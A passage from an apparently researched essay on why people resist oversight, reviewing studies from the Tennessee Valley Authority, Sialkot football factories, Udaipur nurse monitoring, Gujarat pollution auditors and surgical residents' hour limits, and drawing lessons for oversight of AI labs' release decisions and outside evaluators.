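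Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), shows how co-optation can cause another quiet failure. The TVA needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers. Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, which gives outsiders a visible role, from informal co-optation, which gives them real influence. Partly because the colleges got real influence, the TVA gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs and sided with the colleges against other federal farm agencies.

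In Selznick's study, the Tennessee Valley Authority brought in its opponents to neutralise them, but they changed its policy. Co-optation can work in either direction, so an outside evaluator who joins a lab might restrain it or come to see its problems as the lab does. Someone who depends on the lab for access, friends or a next job has reasons to go easy on it. Selznick looked at which policies changed after the outsiders arrived, and that would be a better test of an evaluator's independence than asking either side.

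Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, takes decoupling a step further. Meyer and Rowan thought that formal structures could drift away from the work. Frimpong, a lecturer at a Swiss business school, argues that adding more of them can reduce an organisation's control over its AI systems. He gives four ways this might happen:

- Authority fragments. A bank's lending model may involve technologists, lawyers, compliance staff, data managers and operational managers, none of whom clearly has the power to change it.
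- Symbolic bodies multiply, such as ethics committees without a veto.
- Control moves to outside suppliers, because the bank must answer for a model that it did not build and cannot fully inspect.
- Decisions slow down. People who fear liability, or do not know whose decision it is, wait for someone else to act.

The paper does not test its argument, as Frimpong acknowledges. He calls his six propositions exploratory and does not claim that inversion happens everywhere. He relies on his earlier research with a co-author, which found that many AI governance roles are only advisory and short of resources. That finding supports the view that oversight is often weak, but it does not show that regulation weakened it. Regulators also tend to concentrate on sectors where AI is complex and risky, so heavy regulation and poor control could occur together without one causing the other.

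He also measures lost control partly by how widely decision authority is spread, but oversight often spreads authority on purpose, as in Fama and Jensen's separation of the person who proposes a decision from the person who ratifies it. A better measure would be how quickly an organisation can stop a faulty system. Researchers could time this in drills before and after a new rule takes effect, and compare the change with the change in similar firms not subject to the rule. The argument about suppliers also applies better to banks and hospitals, which often buy their models, than to frontier labs, which build them. His practical advice, to give someone a clear veto and access to the technical facts, is sensible even if the hypothesis is wrong.

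### Who decides that it is resistance?

The people who want a change are usually the ones who call a reaction to it "resistance". Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008), in *Resistance to Change: The Rest of the Story*, argue that this makes the usual account one-sided. It blames the people who have to change and treats their conduct as irrational, when those leading the change may have provoked it, for instance by breaking a promise or never explaining why the change was necessary. Calling the reaction "resistance" then hides the leaders' own mistakes. Ford and his colleagues also argue that objections can be useful, because they keep people talking about the change and may reveal a flaw in it.

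In *Decoding Resistance to Change*, written for managers, Ford and Ford (2009) warn that managers who see resistance as a threat can become defensive and so concerned with being right that they forget what they wanted to achieve. Mascini (2005) raises a similar worry about safety in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*. After a disaster, governments usually tighten the rules, assuming that the rules were good and the people who broke them were wrong.

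This is a strong objection to how overseers often talk. An AI safety team that loses an argument can describe the winners as resistant, and will then have no reason to ask whether its test was good. The accountants in Markus's study had real complaints about their new system, and the corporate staff who called them troublemakers were slow to listen to those complaints.

But objections to a badly run change can still be wrong. An overseer may have explained nothing and still be right that the model is dangerous. Developers can also use labels to avoid an argument, dismissing any control as "bureaucracy" without considering whether it works. Questioning only the overseers' labels would replace a bias toward overseers with a bias toward developers. Defining resistance by conduct also helps, because the word then doesn't imply that either side is right. To judge who is right, a company could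 have independent experts read the overseer's case and the developers' objections without knowing who wrote which.

Treating objections as a resource also has a limit. Managers who listen only to make a change go more smoothly have already decided that it will happen. To give objections an honest hearing, the overseer has to be open to withdrawing the control.

### Where the theories disagree

People may well care about both what they lose and how they lose it. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 data sets and found that fair procedures made the most difference when people got a bad result. If this holds for safety oversight, a fair hearing should help most with the people who have the most to lose, though it may not win them over completely.

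The table shows what each group of theories predicts on its own. To use it, researchers would have to ask about private opinions as well as open complaints, since Meyer and Rowan's work suggests that an office where no one complains may be ignoring the rule.

| Situation | If people resist because they lose power | If people resist because of how the control arrives |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer takes the final say, but hears the team and gives reasons | The team objects as much as it would without a hearing | The team objects much less |
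| An adviser with no veto ignores the team's views and treats teams inconsistently | The team objects little, unless it expects the adviser to gain a veto | The team objects strongly |
| An overseer keeps its veto but starts treating people fairly | Opposition continues | Opposition fades |
| Two people go through the same unfair procedure, and one has far more to lose | The one with more to lose objects far more | Both object about equally |

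## Experiments on control, decision rights and monitoring

A developer who loses the right to make a decision usually loses time, income and authority together, so we can't tell from her objections which loss bothers her. An experimenter can change one of these and hold the others fixed. Economists have done this in laboratories, with students playing for small sums, and in the field, with people doing their usual jobs in Pakistan and India. None of these experiments involved AI developers, but they measured things that are hard to learn from an interview, such as how much money a person will give up to keep the right to decide.

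### Paying to keep a decision

Someone who refuses to hand over a decision may expect to earn more by making it herself, but she may also value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way to isolate the second motive by subtracting what people earn from the decision.

The students played in pairs. One of them, the principal, started with the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost her more but made success more likely. She could keep this right or pass it to her partner, the agent, who might prefer a different project. Before she knew how much effort the agent would make, she had to state the minimum effort from him at which she would hand over the decision. Her answer was binding, so she had no reason to misstate it. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up must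 have been equally attractive to her.

Keeping the decision and giving it up each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later in the experiment, the principals saw the same two gambles as lotteries with no decision attached, and stated what guaranteed sum of money each was worth to them.

Suppose a student who makes a decision herself has an even chance of getting $20 or $10. She will let an agent decide only if the agent works hard enough to give her at least a 75% chance of the $20, with $10 otherwise. If she values a lottery at its average payout, the lottery from deciding herself is worth $15 to her, and the lottery from delegating at the 75% threshold is worth $17.50. Since she is indifferent between deciding and delegating at that threshold, the right to decide must be worth $2.50 to her, or a sixth of $15.

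These numbers are invented, but the real average was similar. Principals valued the lottery they got by handing over control 16.7% more than the one they got by keeping it. The lotteries also paid the other player what the game would have paid him, so generosity or spite can't explain the gap. Principals valued deciding more when more money was at stake, which suggests that they don't care about control only when keeping it costs them very little.

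Nobody knows whether the figure would hold for a decision about an AI model. If it did, a research lead who expected to earn $60,000 by controlling a launch would want about $70,000 to give up that control. The extra $10,000 for control itself is enough to cause a quarrel, but it is only a sixth of the expected pay.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) describes an experiment in which keeping control could cost people money. A principal and an agent both searched for information about the available projects, and the one with authority made the choice. Authority gives a player more reason to search, because he can act on what he finds. A principal can therefore sometimes earn more by giving authority to the agent and letting him do most of the searching, but principals often kept it anyway. Those with authority also searched more than was profitable, while a large percentage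 of those without it searched less than was profitable.

In a lecture on an earlier version of this work, Fehr (2010) reported that a substantial minority of the players without authority made no effort at all, although effort would have earned them money. Fehr also reported that loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, predicted who would hold on to authority.

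Like the players who stopped trying, a team that no longer decides on releases might look less hard for faults in its own model because it sees finding them as someone else's job now. A manager who judged the new control by the number of complaints would miss this. The finding on loss aversion also suggests that withholding a decision from the start is easier than taking it away later. So a lab could give a committee its veto over a new kind of product before any team gets used to releasing that product alone.

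Both games leave out things that matter to a developer. The principals chose whether to hand over the decision, whereas oversight usually takes it from people who did not offer it, and they may mind that more. The students had also known the rules for only half an hour, so they had no special knowledge to defend. On the other hand, nobody blamed them when a project failed, so they had no reason to want someone to share the responsibility. The experiments show that some people value control apart from the money it brings, but people in an office could value it much more or less than the students did.

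### What a minimum does to goodwill

An overseer may also lose something by imposing a control. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured this loss in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), using a game simple enough to work through by hand.

An agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent chooses how many points to give up, and the principal receives twice that number. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either impose a minimum or leave the agent free to give nothing.

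A purely selfish agent gives nothing when there is no minimum and 10 points when the minimum is 10, so imposing the minimum earns the principal 20 points. But an agent who would freely have given 20 may resent the minimum and give exactly 10, so the principal gets 20 points instead of 40. Lost income cannot explain why this agent gave less, because he had been willing to give more than the minimum required.

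Falk and Kosfeld tested minimums of 5, 10 and 20 points with different groups of students, and asked each agent how much they would give with and without the minimum.

| Minimum | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum | Principal's points when agents are free | Principal's points under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
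| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 34.8 | 50.8 |

With the two lower minimums, the principals lost more through reduced goodwill than they gained by forcing selfish agents to give. Only the highest minimum was worth imposing. A weak control may therefore be the worst choice, because it offends people without constraining them much. However, agents who faced no minimum gave less in the last group than in the first, even though both could give whatever they liked. Something besides the minimum must have differed between the groups, perhaps only chance, so comparing the two gifts within each row is safer than comparing rows.

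Whether a control backfires depends on who is subject to it. Suppose selfish agents give nothing when free and 10 under a minimum, while generous ones give 30 when free and 20 under the minimum. If a third of the agents are selfish, the average gift is 20 without the minimum and about 16.7 with it, so the principal should not impose it. If two-thirds are selfish, the averages are 10 and 13.3, so she should. Similarly, a regulator that has to deal with every lab could be right to impose a rule even if a lab that trusts its researchers is right to oppose it.

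Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 students in all. They mostly found that agents held back some goodwill under a minimum, but much less than in the original experiment, and too little to make control a clear mistake for the principal. People who cite the 2006 result as proof that oversight destroys motivation therefore claim too much. The two papers suggest that some people do resent a control that takes nothing from them, but that their resentment often doesn't outweigh the benefit of control to the overseer.

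Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the rules of the game, rather than the principal, set the minimum of 10. Agents in this version gave more than agents whose principal had imposed the same minimum. Many of the agents who gave less under a chosen minimum said they took it as a sign of distrust. Reactance, the urge to recover a threatened freedom, might also explain the difference, since agents under a built-in minimum never had the freedom to give less. Either way, researchers may take less offence at a legal requirement that binds every lab than at the same requirement from their own chief executive.

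This is the best laboratory evidence that how a control is introduced affects how people respond to it. But the control was only a minimum contribution, and the agents kept most of their discretion. A research lead who faces a veto can show her displeasure by giving a little less only if she withholds something the overseer needs, such as her knowledge of the model.

### The football cutters of Sialkot

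Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. The most common design has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers called cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die their team invented that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. They conservatively estimate that it reduced a firm's total costs by about 1%, which is worth having in an industry with an average profit margin of 8%.

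In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They were so confident these firms would use it that they planned to study how the idea spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. When the researchers asked the others why they hadn't, the most common answer was resistance from employees.

More than 90% of the firms in the area paid their workers purely by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. A cutter on $150 a month who works 10% more slowly loses $15 a month, while the owner of a typical firm saves about $413. The cutters had no authority to reject the die, but the owners depended on them to report whether it was any good, and some cutters misinformed their employers. Like Crozier's mechanics, they had power because they knew something their superiors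 did not.

One large firm outside the group of 35 heard about the die and bought 40. It paid its cutters a fixed monthly salary and a performance bonus, so a slower die did not threaten their wages in the same way. One firm is weak evidence, but this case gave the researchers an idea for a second experiment.

In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They reminded firms in one group of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. In the other group, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered bonuses to two employees at each firm, $150 to a cutter and $120 to a printer, each worth about a month's earnings. To collect the bonus, the employee had to show the owner that he could use the die competently.

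Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the bonus group had adopted it and none in the other group had. If the same five firms would have adopted it anyway, chance would have put them all in the bonus group only about one time in fifty, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points, but with so few firms the true figure could be well above or below that.

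The two bonuses came to $270 a firm, less than a typical firm would save in a month. The owners could have paid this themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that the owners had not thought of it, or that changing how they paid people seemed more trouble than it was worth. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, adds that neither the ability of managers and employees, nor the firm's size, nor the quality of its output explained slow adoption.

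These results are strong evidence that lost income causes resistance. Opposition fell when a bonus made up for what the cutters stood to lose, even though their place in the factory stayed the same. But to earn the bonus, a cutter had to use the die well in front of his employer, which also ended his advantage in knowing more about it than the owner did. Some owners may have adopted the die because of what they saw, regardless of how their cutters felt about the money. Atkin and colleagues argue against a simpler objection, that the second experiment only reminded owners that the die existed. They offered the other group another demonstration without a bonus, but they did not test what would happen if a firm's own cutter showed the owner the die for no extra pay.

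The cutters had good reason to worry about their wages, because they could not have known beforehand that the new die would slow them only slightly in the long run. But what they told their employers about the die was untrue, whether or not they believed it. An overseer who hears that a safety test is useless might therefore ask what the person complaining stands to lose from it. If it is a bonus, the complaint may disappear when the company pays the bonus anyway, and the overseer can then consider any criticism of the test that remains.

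For the Friday release, the company could promise the lead her full bonus even if a safety review delays the launch. She would still lose the decision, so any remaining opposition would be stronger evidence that she objects to losing control. Losses on shares are harder to offset, because an employer can hardly compensate everybody for a fall in the share price. A month's pay was also a large sum to a cutter with few other options, but it might mean little to a wealthy researcher whom other labs want to hire and who may care more about the model than the money.

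Bartling and his colleagues in Zurich held the money constant and found that control was worth about a sixth more, while the researchers in Sialkot changed the money and persuaded five of 13 firms. Nobody has offered the same group of people compensation for lost income, a share in the decision, or both, so a lab cannot learn from these experiments which would do more to reduce opposition.

### Nurses with a time clock

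In Sialkot, the resistance came from the people whose work was changing, but in the Indian district of Udaipur, managers as well as staff undermined the monitoring. Government nurses there ran small rural health centres, which an earlier survey had found closed more than half the time during opening hours. The district administration agreed to a monitoring scheme with Seva Mandir, a local charity. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster reported the results in 2008 in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*.

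At randomly chosen centres, nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir collected the registers and reported the absences. The administration was supposed to reduce the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days and suspend those who kept doing so. The researchers also sent people to visit the centres unannounced, so that they could measure attendance without relying on the stamps.

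The scheme worked very well at first. Once the administration began to enforce the penalties, monitored nurses were at work about twice as often as the others. Money clearly mattered to them, since the charity had no authority over anybody and its records mattered only because they threatened the nurses' pay.

The local health administration then allowed the nurses to claim more and more "exempt days". On these days a nurse had official permission to be somewhere else, such as at a meeting, and was not counted as absent. About 18 months after the scheme began, monitored nurses were at work no more often than unmonitored ones, although the machines still worked and the charity still collected the registers. This is an unusually well-measured case of decoupling, since the district still had a system of outside monitoring on paper.

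The experiment shows that monitoring with penalties caused the early rise in attendance, because chance alone determined which nurses had a machine. It provides much less evidence about why the administrators let the scheme decay. They may have wanted to avoid trouble with their staff, or resented an outside charity whose records determined whom they had to punish. Some of the exempt days may also have been genuine, since the nurses had duties in the villages as well as at the centres. The researchers did not assign administrators at random to different arrangements, so the theories of lost power and symbolic compliance both remain possible.

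Few villagers came to the nurses' defence or complained about their absence, and most already preferred private healers. Wilson's theory predicts this pattern. The scheme cost the nurses a good deal of free time and income, while each villager gained only slightly better access to a service they seldom used.

Seva Mandir had more success in its own schools. In an experiment that Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan published in 2012, teachers at some of the charity's one-teacher schools had a pupil photograph them at the start and end of each day, with a camera that recorded the time. Their pay depended on the number of days they taught. Absence fell from 42% to 21%, and the improvement lasted throughout the study, which followed the schools for more than two years.

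The teachers had at least as much to lose as the nurses, so the size of the loss can't explain why one scheme lasted and the other did not. A more likely reason is that the charity both read the record and paid the teachers, whereas in the health centres it kept the record but somebody else decided what counted as an absence. The schemes also differed in other ways, such as the teachers having short contracts and no government department to appeal to.

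This suggests that an AI lab should ask who can grant exceptions. If an outside evaluator records every breach of a testing rule but the head of product decides which breaches to excuse, the record may be accurate and still have no effect. A published monthly count of exceptions would have revealed the problem in Udaipur long before attendance had fallen all the way back.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

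An overseer can also fail because it depends on the people it oversees. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the environmental regulator required heavily polluting plants to be audited yearly by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the plant's business to a more lenient firm.

Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and left about half of them under the old rules. For the other half:

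- the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers went back to some of the plants to repeat the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate earned more.

The old audits were of little use. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Across the pollutants, about 29% of the old audit readings wrongly showed compliance. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80%, which would leave roughly 6% of readings.

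Many of the audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the central fund paid them than at those where the plant did. The improvement therefore came from the same firms responding to different incentives, rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This suggests that choosing people of good character is not enough to be the main protection for an audit.

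Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of this size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but the auditors achieved it without any power to close a plant or order it to install a filter. The regulator had those powers and could use honest reports to decide where to apply them. Inspection can therefore change what a company does, provided that someone with stronger powers reads the results.

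The plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements as a package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Central payment alone might have achieved little if no one had checked the auditors' readings, since an auditor on a fixed fee can save work by inventing them. The researchers measured reports and emissions, but not how the plant managers felt. The managers had lost the right to choose an auditor, which had helped protect them from the regulator, but the experiment does not show how strongly they would have opposed a permanent change in the law.

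More oversight of the same kind does not always help. In another experiment, run in Gujarat at the same time as the audit experiment and published in 2018, the same four economists and the regulator doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator's staff used their own judgement to choose plants, they were better at finding the extreme violators, whom the regulator was most likely to punish. Random selection therefore seems a poor way to choose which plants to inspect, even if it seems to work well for assigning auditors to them.

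Frontier labs mostly choose their own outside evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did under the old arrangement. But the remedy would be harder to copy. Engineers can measure the smoke from a chimney again to check whether the auditor lied, whereas competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and there may be no later measurement to settle it. That would make it difficult to pay evaluators for accuracy, and paying them for each fault they find would give them a reason to exaggerate.

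Random assignment also requires enough auditors of about equal ability. Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them by lottery, but few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and a lab could reasonably object to a randomly chosen evaluator that also works for its closest rival. But a central fund would not need a lottery. A lab could keep the right to reject an evaluator with a real conflict of interest while the fund set and paid the fee, so that the evaluator could report bad news without risking its next payment.

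## Field studies of surgeons and laboratory scientists

A few researchers have spent months watching surgeons and scientists whose work came under new rules. The researchers saw who objected, how colleagues responded, and what people did when their managers were not there, though they could not change one thing at a time, as an experimenter can.

The fullest account concerns surgical residents, qualified doctors who train in a hospital for several years to become surgeons. American residents used to work 100 to 120 hours a week. In 2002 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits training programmes, announced a limit of 80 hours from July 2003. Surgeons could no longer decide for themselves how long a trainee should stay at work, though the council would not review how they treated patients. A hospital that broke the limit could lose its accreditation.

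In *Operating Room* (2009), Kellogg, a management researcher at MIT, reported on 15 months of fieldwork in two teaching hospitals, which she called Advent and Bayshore. She arrived three months before the hospitals introduced new schedules and spent at least 20 hours a week in each for the first eight months. She watched operations, evening handovers and conversations over lunch. She later compared Advent with a third hospital, Calhoun, and published a longer account in a book, *Challenging Operations* (2011).

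### What a shorter week would cost

The two hospitals had nearly identical plans. Each added a night team of three residents, so that the others would rarely have to stay overnight. First-year residents, called interns, usually worked from four in the morning until nine at night. Under the plans, they would work from six in the morning until about seven in the evening and hand unfinished work to the night team. Residents earned a fixed salary, so nobody would lose pay.

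The staff surgeons, who had finished their training, would work as many hours as before and expected they would need to discuss each patient with more people. Many also believed that patients did best when one resident followed them from admission to discharge, and that trainees learned surgery by being there.

The more senior residents' objections are harder to understand, because the plan would cut their week from about 100 hours to 80 and they did not mind spending fewer nights in the hospital. Many objected because an intern could now hand routine jobs, such as admission paperwork, to a more senior resident on the night team. They had done these jobs as interns, and no longer having to do them was a mark of rank. According to MIT News, Kellogg was surprised that "many trainees themselves didn't want" shorter hours, even though they often fell asleep while she was observing them.

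Both hospitals cut the nights on call without much trouble, which brought interns at Bayshore down from about 120 hours a week to 100. The fight was over the final 20-hour cut, which was possible only if senior residents took on low-ranking work. This is good evidence that people will oppose a loss of standing even when the change gives them free time and doesn't affect their income. But the senior residents also said that handovers were dangerous, and some of them surely believed it, so standing was not the only issue.

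Other residents wanted the change. In private interviews beforehand, 12 of 28 senior and chief (fifth-year) residents at Advent supported it, as did 11 of 17 at Bayshore. Supporters included women, men who wanted more time at home, and residents who enjoyed caring for patients outside the operating theatre. The directors of surgery also supported the limit, because they feared losing accreditation and hoped that shorter hours would attract better applicants. But they did not make residents fill in time sheets, because the council could have asked to see them.

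### A private room and a shared lounge

At both hospitals, interns began handing over routine tasks, but opponents soon made them stop. Senior residents rolled their eyes, said the tasks were interns' work, and gossiped about those who handed them over to the staff surgeons, some of whom then put less effort into teaching those interns. The gossip was a serious threat because a resident needs a good reputation with the surgeons to get the next post.

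About five months after the start, supporters persuaded the directors to restate the rule, and the interns tried again. Opponents on the night team then "forgot" some of the jobs. When missing tests or paperwork disrupted an operation, opponents among the chief residents blamed the intern.

The hospitals then diverged. Once a stable pattern had emerged, interns at Advent handed over routine work in 91% of the 35 handovers that Kellogg tracked, compared with none of 30 at Bayshore.

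She attributes the difference to the teams' afternoon meetings. At Advent, the chief, the senior resident and the intern met in a private room, usually with the night doctor, because residents saw their lounge, which had a television and no computers, as a place to relax. The hospital had drawn up the schedule before the year began, and 15 of the 48 monthly teams happened to include only supporters of the change. Those teams could work out the new system without an opponent listening. Bayshore had teams of supporters too, but they met in the residents' lounge, where other residents were using the computers, and seldom with everyone present.

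The meetings let teams agree in advance on how to handle even small problems. Interns who no longer came in at four had no time to write up their patients' notes before the morning's operations. A team at Advent agreed that the night doctor would write the notes, and that after a busy night the intern could write them later in the day. At Bayshore a night doctor also offered to write the notes, but one night she did not finish them. The team had never discussed what to do in that case, so the intern tried to write the rest during a conference and blamed himself for being late.

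Advent's supporters kept handing over work, and the disruption eventually became a crisis for the staff surgeons. Ten and a half months after the start, the surgeons accepted a proposal they had earlier refused. It moved an intern from the day staff into one of the night posts, replacing the senior residents who had taken turns in it and had resisted the most. Bayshore's supporters made the same proposal, and the surgeons there also refused it because they would lose help during the day. But Bayshore's supporters then gave up, so the surgeons there never faced a crisis.

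The settlement at Advent also left senior residents with less to lose, because interns now handed some of the routine work to other interns. In the football factories of Sialkot, opposition fell when a bonus covered the cutters' losses, and Advent's surgeons may have unintentionally removed a loss in a similar way. This can't be the whole explanation, because one senior resident on the night team still had to do interns' work, and whoever held that post now accepted it. Residents told Kellogg that the chiefs and surgeons had come to support handovers, and that anyone who resisted alone would have stood out.

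### Mockery as a defence

Supporters of the reform at Calhoun held private meetings and it still failed, so such meetings cannot explain the outcome there. For *Making the Cut*, Kellogg (2012) interviewed 30 interns and chief residents at Calhoun and Advent, all but one of them both before and after the change. Thirteen of the 16 at Calhoun began as supporters, compared with ten of the 14 at Advent. By the end of the year, everyone she interviewed at Advent consistently followed the new practices, including the former opponents. At Calhoun only three people did, all women chief residents.

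Opponents at both hospitals had tried to separate the men who supported the change from the women. Surgeons' traditional ideal was the "iron man", who trusted nobody else with his patients and more or less lived in the hospital. Opponents described sharing work and going home on time as feminine, and called men who did so "weak" or "girls". They also rewarded men who gave up the new practices. One intern at Advent who ignored the new rules got to remove a patient's spleen, an operation that usually went to someone two or three years ahead of him.

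Kellogg thinks these tactics worked at Calhoun because the men there already felt that women threatened their position. Three of Calhoun's eight chief residents that year were women, which was unusual. Advent had one woman among its seven. Calhoun's women also behaved more like the high-ranking men, for instance by telling a staff surgeon to move over during an operation. All seven men at Calhoun who had supported the reform expressed concern about seeming feminine, while none of the six at Advent did. One male chief at Calhoun who had supported the reform changed his vote for a teaching award so that "the women wouldn't win".

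The interns' behaviour is the best evidence that the men were protecting their status as well as avoiding punishment. Calhoun's male interns stopped handing over work even under women chiefs, who wanted them to hand it over. The female interns stopped only under male chiefs. If the interns had feared only their current chief's anger, the men and women should have behaved alike. But there were only eight interns, and the men might also have worried that their next chief would hear they had handed over work.

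Calhoun's residents falsified the time sheets they sent to the accreditation council. One intern said, "I would be a fool to report Calhoun and ruin my own training." An overseer that relies on reports from junior staff gets its information from people whose careers depend on the organisation it oversees.

Kellogg expects opponents to use the same tactic with traits other than gender, wherever they can link a reform to people of lower standing, such as when doctors dismiss a colleague who follows standard treatment plans as one of the "business types". In an AI company, engineers might treat a developer who wants more outside review as if they belonged to the legal department.

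### What three hospitals can show

Before the change began, Kellogg asked people whether they supported it, so her division into supporters and opponents does not depend on the outcome. She also observed Bayshore long enough to see the order of events. Someone who visited only at the end of the year would have found little open conflict and might have concluded that residents had never wanted to hand over their work.

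Kellogg's explanations are hard to confirm because Advent was the only success among three hospitals and differed from the other two in several ways. In 2009 she attributed Advent's success to private meetings, and in 2012 to the weaker threat to men's status. The later explanation might also apply to Bayshore, where women made up 39% of the residents, compared with 26% at Advent. Kellogg originally thought this should have made change easier at Bayshore, because women were more likely to support it. By her later reasoning, the larger share of women could have made the men more defensive, although that argument was mainly about women in senior posts.

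Kellogg chose the hospitals for their similarity and looked for the cause of their different results after she knew those results. She acknowledges that she may have missed differences in personality or social skill. In *Hot Lights and Cold Steel*, she also compared her observations at an elite hospital with field studies of similar hospitals from the 1970s and 1990s, to examine why people with little power often fail to use arguments for change that are already available to them. The older studies add cases, but medicine also changed in other ways over those decades.

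National figures suggest that Bayshore and Calhoun were not unusual. In the first year of the limit, interns complied with it in only a third of general surgery programmes. Kellogg describes compliance in the other two-thirds as merely ceremonial, or decoupled. That seems too strong, because a hospital that tries to comply can still break the limit if it has too few doctors.

The observer also decides what counts as resistance. A night doctor who deliberately leaves a test undone is clearly resisting, but one who warns an intern that "things fall through the cracks" in handovers may be right. At Bayshore, an intern and a night doctor who both supported the change misunderstood each other about a laboratory test, and a patient with an infected colon did not get the test. Kellogg presents this as a problem that a team meeting could have solved, but a surgeon could reasonably say it was the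 danger he had warned about.

Kellogg did not measure whether patients were harmed. Former opponents of the change at Advent told her that care had not suffered, but by then they had accepted it and had a reason to view it favorably.

### Were the surgeons right?

Two large randomised trials later tested part of the surgeons' objection. By then the accreditation council had added limits on single shifts, including a maximum of 16 hours for interns. The FIRST trial, which Karl Bilimoria and colleagues published in 2016, assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to keep those rules or to let residents work longer shifts with shorter breaks between them. The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 programmes in internal medicine, and its main results appeared in 2018 and 2019. Every programme in both trials kept the 80-hour week, so neither trial tested the weekly limit that Kellogg studied.

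| Result | Standard shift rules | Flexible shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery: patients who died or had a serious complication | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| Surgery: residents who reported leaving during an operation | 13.2% | 7.0% |
| Surgery: residents who reported handing over a patient with an active problem | 46.3% | 32.0% |
| Surgery: residents dissatisfied with their education | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Surgery: residents dissatisfied with their well-being | 12.0% | 14.9% |
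| Internal medicine: patients who died within 30 days, in the year before the trial and then during it | 12.7%, then 12.2% | 12.6%, then 12.5% |

The surgeons were right that strict limits interrupt care. Residents under the standard rules were nearly twice as likely to report leaving in the middle of an operation, and they handed over more patients at awkward moments. But these interruptions did not visibly change how many patients died or had serious complications, perhaps because the surgeons and nurses who stayed made up for them.

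The trials also give little support to the idea that limits on single shifts save lives. In internal medicine, the death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points more under the standard rules than under flexible shifts. That would be four lives in every thousand patients, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept flexible shifts if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point, or ten deaths in a thousand. Passing this test would not rule out a smaller difference that patients would still care about.

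Trainees' views depended on the specialty. In surgery, residents with flexible shifts thought the rules did less damage to patients' safety and to their own training, but more to their lives outside the hospital. The difference in overall well-being was small enough to be due to chance. In internal medicine, interns with flexible shifts were more often dissatisfied with both their education and their well-being, whereas the directors of their programmes, who had gained discretion over the schedule, were more satisfied, for instance with the time for bedside teaching.

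Other trials suggest that the surgeons' warning is sound under some conditions. Kellogg cites a 2004 experiment in intensive care in which interns made fewer serious errors when they worked shorter hours. However, Christopher Landrigan, who had led that experiment, and his colleagues reported in 2020 that residents in six children's intensive care units made more serious errors on a schedule without 24-hour shifts. Residents on that schedule also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Limiting hours may therefore do harm if the hospital does not hire anyone to cover the lost hours.

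The resisters eventually won part of what they wanted. In 2017 the council dropped the 16-hour limit for interns and allowed them 24-hour shifts, plus some time to hand over patients, but it kept the 80-hour week. The evidence supports this kind of compromise better than it supports either side's original claims. It also shows that a profession's objection can be worth testing even when the profession is defending its rank.

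### Safety officers among scientists

Some overseers have gained authority by doing the kind of menial work that senior residents refused in order to protect their rank. Ruthanne Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) draws on fieldwork at an American research university to compare two groups of safety professionals who dealt with the same scientists. The safety staff had formal authority over the laboratories, but that does not guarantee that eminent professors will listen. The scientists deferred more to the group that kept its routine chores than to the group that passed them to other people so that it could concentrate on expert work.

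Huising's explanation is that the chores regularly brought these professionals into the laboratories, where they learned how each one worked and got to know the people. Scientists were then more willing to do what they asked. The result is surprising because occupations usually try to raise their standing by shedding menial work. The comparison is useful because both groups faced the same scientists in the same university. But the groups were responsible for different hazards, and scientists may take some hazards more seriously than others.

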